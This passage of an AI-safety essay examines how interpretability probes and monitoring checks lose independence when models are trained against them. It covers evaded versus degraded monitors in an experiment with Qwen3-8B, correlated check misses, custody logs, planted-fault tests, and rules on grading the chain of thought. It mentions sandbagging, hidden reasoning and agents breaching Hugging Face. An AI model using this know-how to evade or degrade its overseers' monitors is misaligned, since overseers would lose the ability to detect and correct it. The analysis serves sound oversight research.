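Nanda concedes that re-fitting would probably make the training more effective, since the model couldn't lower the penalty just by moving away from an outdated direction. He describes his worry as an intuition that needs testing. In the coding experiments of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, re-fitting the probes periodically made little difference to how often training produced honest models. But those experiments used a penalty on the reward, with no gradient through the probe, so they provide little evidence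 about a penalty in the loss.

A release gate can amount to re-fitting the probe during training, with more time between rounds. This happens if the developer fits a new probe to each candidate, rejects the candidate, and adjusts the next run to lower that probe's reading. A probe fitted after training stays independent only as long as the developer doesn't use its result to guide the next run.

### How two checks can fail together

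Keeping a check out of the loss doesn't make it independent of the checks that are in the loss. Both may have the same blind spots. If each check misses a share $m$ of harmful changes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two checks each miss 20% of harmful changes ($m$ = 20%) and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of harmful changes would get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% would get past both, and at a correlation of 1 the second check would add nothing. Two probes that read different layers could easily have highly correlated misses if a developer fitted both to the same examples of role-played deception.

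Training can also make a check less reliable even if it never used that check. A model trained against one monitor learns to produce text that the monitor accepts, and that text may mislead other monitors too. Checks that start with different blind spots could still become less reliable together during training.

In one proposed experiment, a researcher would train models with known faults against one of several methods for detecting misalignment. The researcher would then measure how much the faults had declined and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting any that remain.

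### Training against one check and measuring the others

The closest result so far comes from *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (Aether Research, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, in the same coding setting as *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Four of their six checks were language models that graded how suspicious the answer looked, with or without the chain of thought. A weaker monitor (AUROC 0.90) and a stronger one (0.99) each came in both versions. The other two checks were probes, one of them fitted to examples of hard-coding on the same problems. In each run, the researchers used one check to penalise the model's reward and measured all six.

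They distinguish a check that the model evades from one that training degrades. A model evades a check when its hard-coded answers score as less suspicious than before. A check degrades when it separates hard-coded from honest answers less well, which the researchers measure by

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{hard-coded}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma},$$

the gap between the average scores, in standard deviations. In this invented example, the standard deviation is 1 and the check flags any score above 7:

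| State of the check | Honest average | Hard-coded average | $d'$ | Hard-coded answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 9 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16% | 0% |
| Degraded | 8 | 9 | 1 | 98% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold to 4 fully restores the evaded check, but no threshold fully restores the degraded one. At a threshold of 8.5, the degraded check would catch 69% of the hard-coded answers but also flag 31% of the honest ones.

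Training against a probe strongly degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker monitors seemed to degrade the probes. The stronger monitors were very hard to evade, and training against them seemed to make most of the other checks better at telling the answers apart. The researchers couldn't have predicted whether probes and monitors would harm or help each other. Evasion tended to spread from one check to another more than degradation did, so resetting the thresholds after training could save some held-out checks.

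In one training run against a weaker monitor, the $d'$ of a stronger held-out monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The held-out monitor had begun to rate honest answers as suspicious, while its suspicion of dishonest answers had not fallen. The probes also rated honest answers as suspicious and could no longer distinguish them from dishonest ones. If the threshold stayed the same, a gate with this fault would raise false alarms rather than miss bad models, and a developer might well respond by raising the threshold.

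These results come from one model in one environment and have wide margins of error. The researchers think a company that trains on language-model monitors and evaluates with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. They recommend that the company have some evidence or theory for this before it relies on the held-out check.

These probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, but a release gate usually reads the candidate's own activations. Representation drift could therefore weaken a gate further, in ways this experiment was not designed to measure. The experiment also did not include trait vectors or crosscoders.

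### Probes, records and custody

The simplest precaution is to fit the gate's probe only after training ends. This protects against a model that has moved away from an old probe's direction, and Nanda expects it to work in most cases if the training used a fixed probe. It doesn't protect against faults missing from the labelled examples.

A developer can address that weakness by using different layers and different data for each probe, though the data probably matters more. It could fit one probe to role-played deception, another to models with planted faults, and a third to real incidents, then test how often they miss the same changes. If two probes each miss 8 of 40 planted changes, they would share one or two misses if their errors were independent. Five shared misses would suggest a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors.

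The developer could also keep the version of the model from before training on its internals began. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes running the evaluations on that version, trusting the new version no more than the old one, and offering customers both. The developer then has a model whose internal readings nobody has trained on, but testing it can't detect faults that the later training introduced.

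Recording each use of the gate protects against slow leakage from the check into training, including overfitting through repeated submission. Each entry could name the checkpoint, the person who asked, what they learned and what they changed afterwards. Leakage also depends on how much each result reveals. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information, a score with 100 possible values reveals up to about 6.6 bits, and a list of features with example prompts reveals far more. Staff need that list to find the cause of a failure, but because it reveals so much, a developer might share it only for checks it is willing to retire.

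In the Aether experiments, checks tended to degrade gradually, so a team that takes a few readings during training could notice the decline in time to stop the run. But if the team adjusts training after each reading, it is using the held-out check as a target.

Having a separate team keep the prompts, the probe and the log makes the record more believable, because the people who want the model to pass don't control them. Outside evaluators have another reason to want this separation. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities while keeping most of those capabilities. METR proposes that evaluators actively try to draw the capabilities out. For an internal gate, the separate team could similarly choose new prompts for each candidate model.

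Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample the run's checkpoints. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study the models' internals.

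None of this amounts to custody of a held-out internal check. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. That is a good use of interpretability, but it doesn't provide independent evidence for the gate. Zvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged, and that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An outsider would need employee-level access to verify a record of how the company had used its gate.

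### Planting a change to test the gate

Even with all these precautions, the gate may not work on the latest model. A developer can test this by giving a copy of the model worse values and seeing whether the gate blocks it. Anthropic has run auditing competitions of this sort, in which teams searched for an objective that the organisers had planted in a model.

If the developer plants the change in a finished candidate, it learns whether the gate can still detect the change in that model. To learn whether training hides bad values, it has to plant the change first, then put the altered copy through the same training as the candidate, including any penalty on internal signals. The custodian then tests the copy with a private set of prompts that bring out the planted disposition. If the disposition is gone, the training may remove such faults. If it remains and the gate doesn't flag the copy,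 the training produces obfuscation, and a pass for the real candidate is very weak evidence that its values are good.

Repeating the full training run would often cost too much, so most developers would have to use a shortened version, which might apply less training pressure. They would also need many planted changes, since a gate that caught all 10 in a test could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%. Diluting the planted examples with unrelated data would keep the changes from being unrealistically easy to find.

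A developer that improves its gate after each failure will gradually fit the gate to the planted changes, so it should hold back some of those changes, as it does with the check itself. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of bad values that someone thought to plant.

### Developers' rules for the chain of thought

Developers have said much more about the chain of thought than about activations. OpenAI's 2025 paper recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. Researchers who welcomed this recommendation noted that Anthropic had stated a similar policy.

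OpenAI made its rule more specific after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also call for blocking thresholds on how often models recognise tests, and for storing agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter. A developer could store the record of its gate the same way. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes them as initial.

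A rule like this is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had seen the chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges the results to be moderately strong evidence that this did no serious damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and a standard score for monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the comparison is weaker for Thinking, which reasons more.

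Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that developers can accidentally put training pressure in many ways on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations can then badly mislead them. It also credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly. Neither company had intended to train on the reasoning, so these lapses are a strong argument for keeping records.

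Some training on the chain of thought is also deliberate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that OpenAI's deliberative alignment method first teaches a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules. In the original version, however, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage does not see the reasoning. The post also cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that rewards on the reasoning reduced monitorability when they conflicted with the reward for the answer. Rewarding clear writing may therefore do less harm than penalising signs of cheating while cheating still earns the highest score.

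Leaving the reasoning ungraded also does not guarantee that a model will write it down. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which has started a dispute. Companies can at least track this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and it has published many of its tests for other developers to use.

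### Whether activations have a similar rule

No developer appears to have published an equivalent rule for activations. OpenAI has good reason to consider one because it now uses activations to monitor models during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system whose first layer uses activation probes. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use in suspicious cases and alert a person if necessary. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, but the article mentions no limit on using the probes' scores in training.

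The obvious first rule, and the easiest to audit, would be to keep the scores out of the reward. Some indirect pressure to pass the check would remain, because staff stop runs and repair training tasks when a probe raises an alarm. Accepting that pressure to prevent an attack is sensible, since OpenAI found that its new system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before its agents breached Hugging Face. But the company would then need a separate internal check for the release decision, with its own data and custodian, and a rule against using that check to monitor training.
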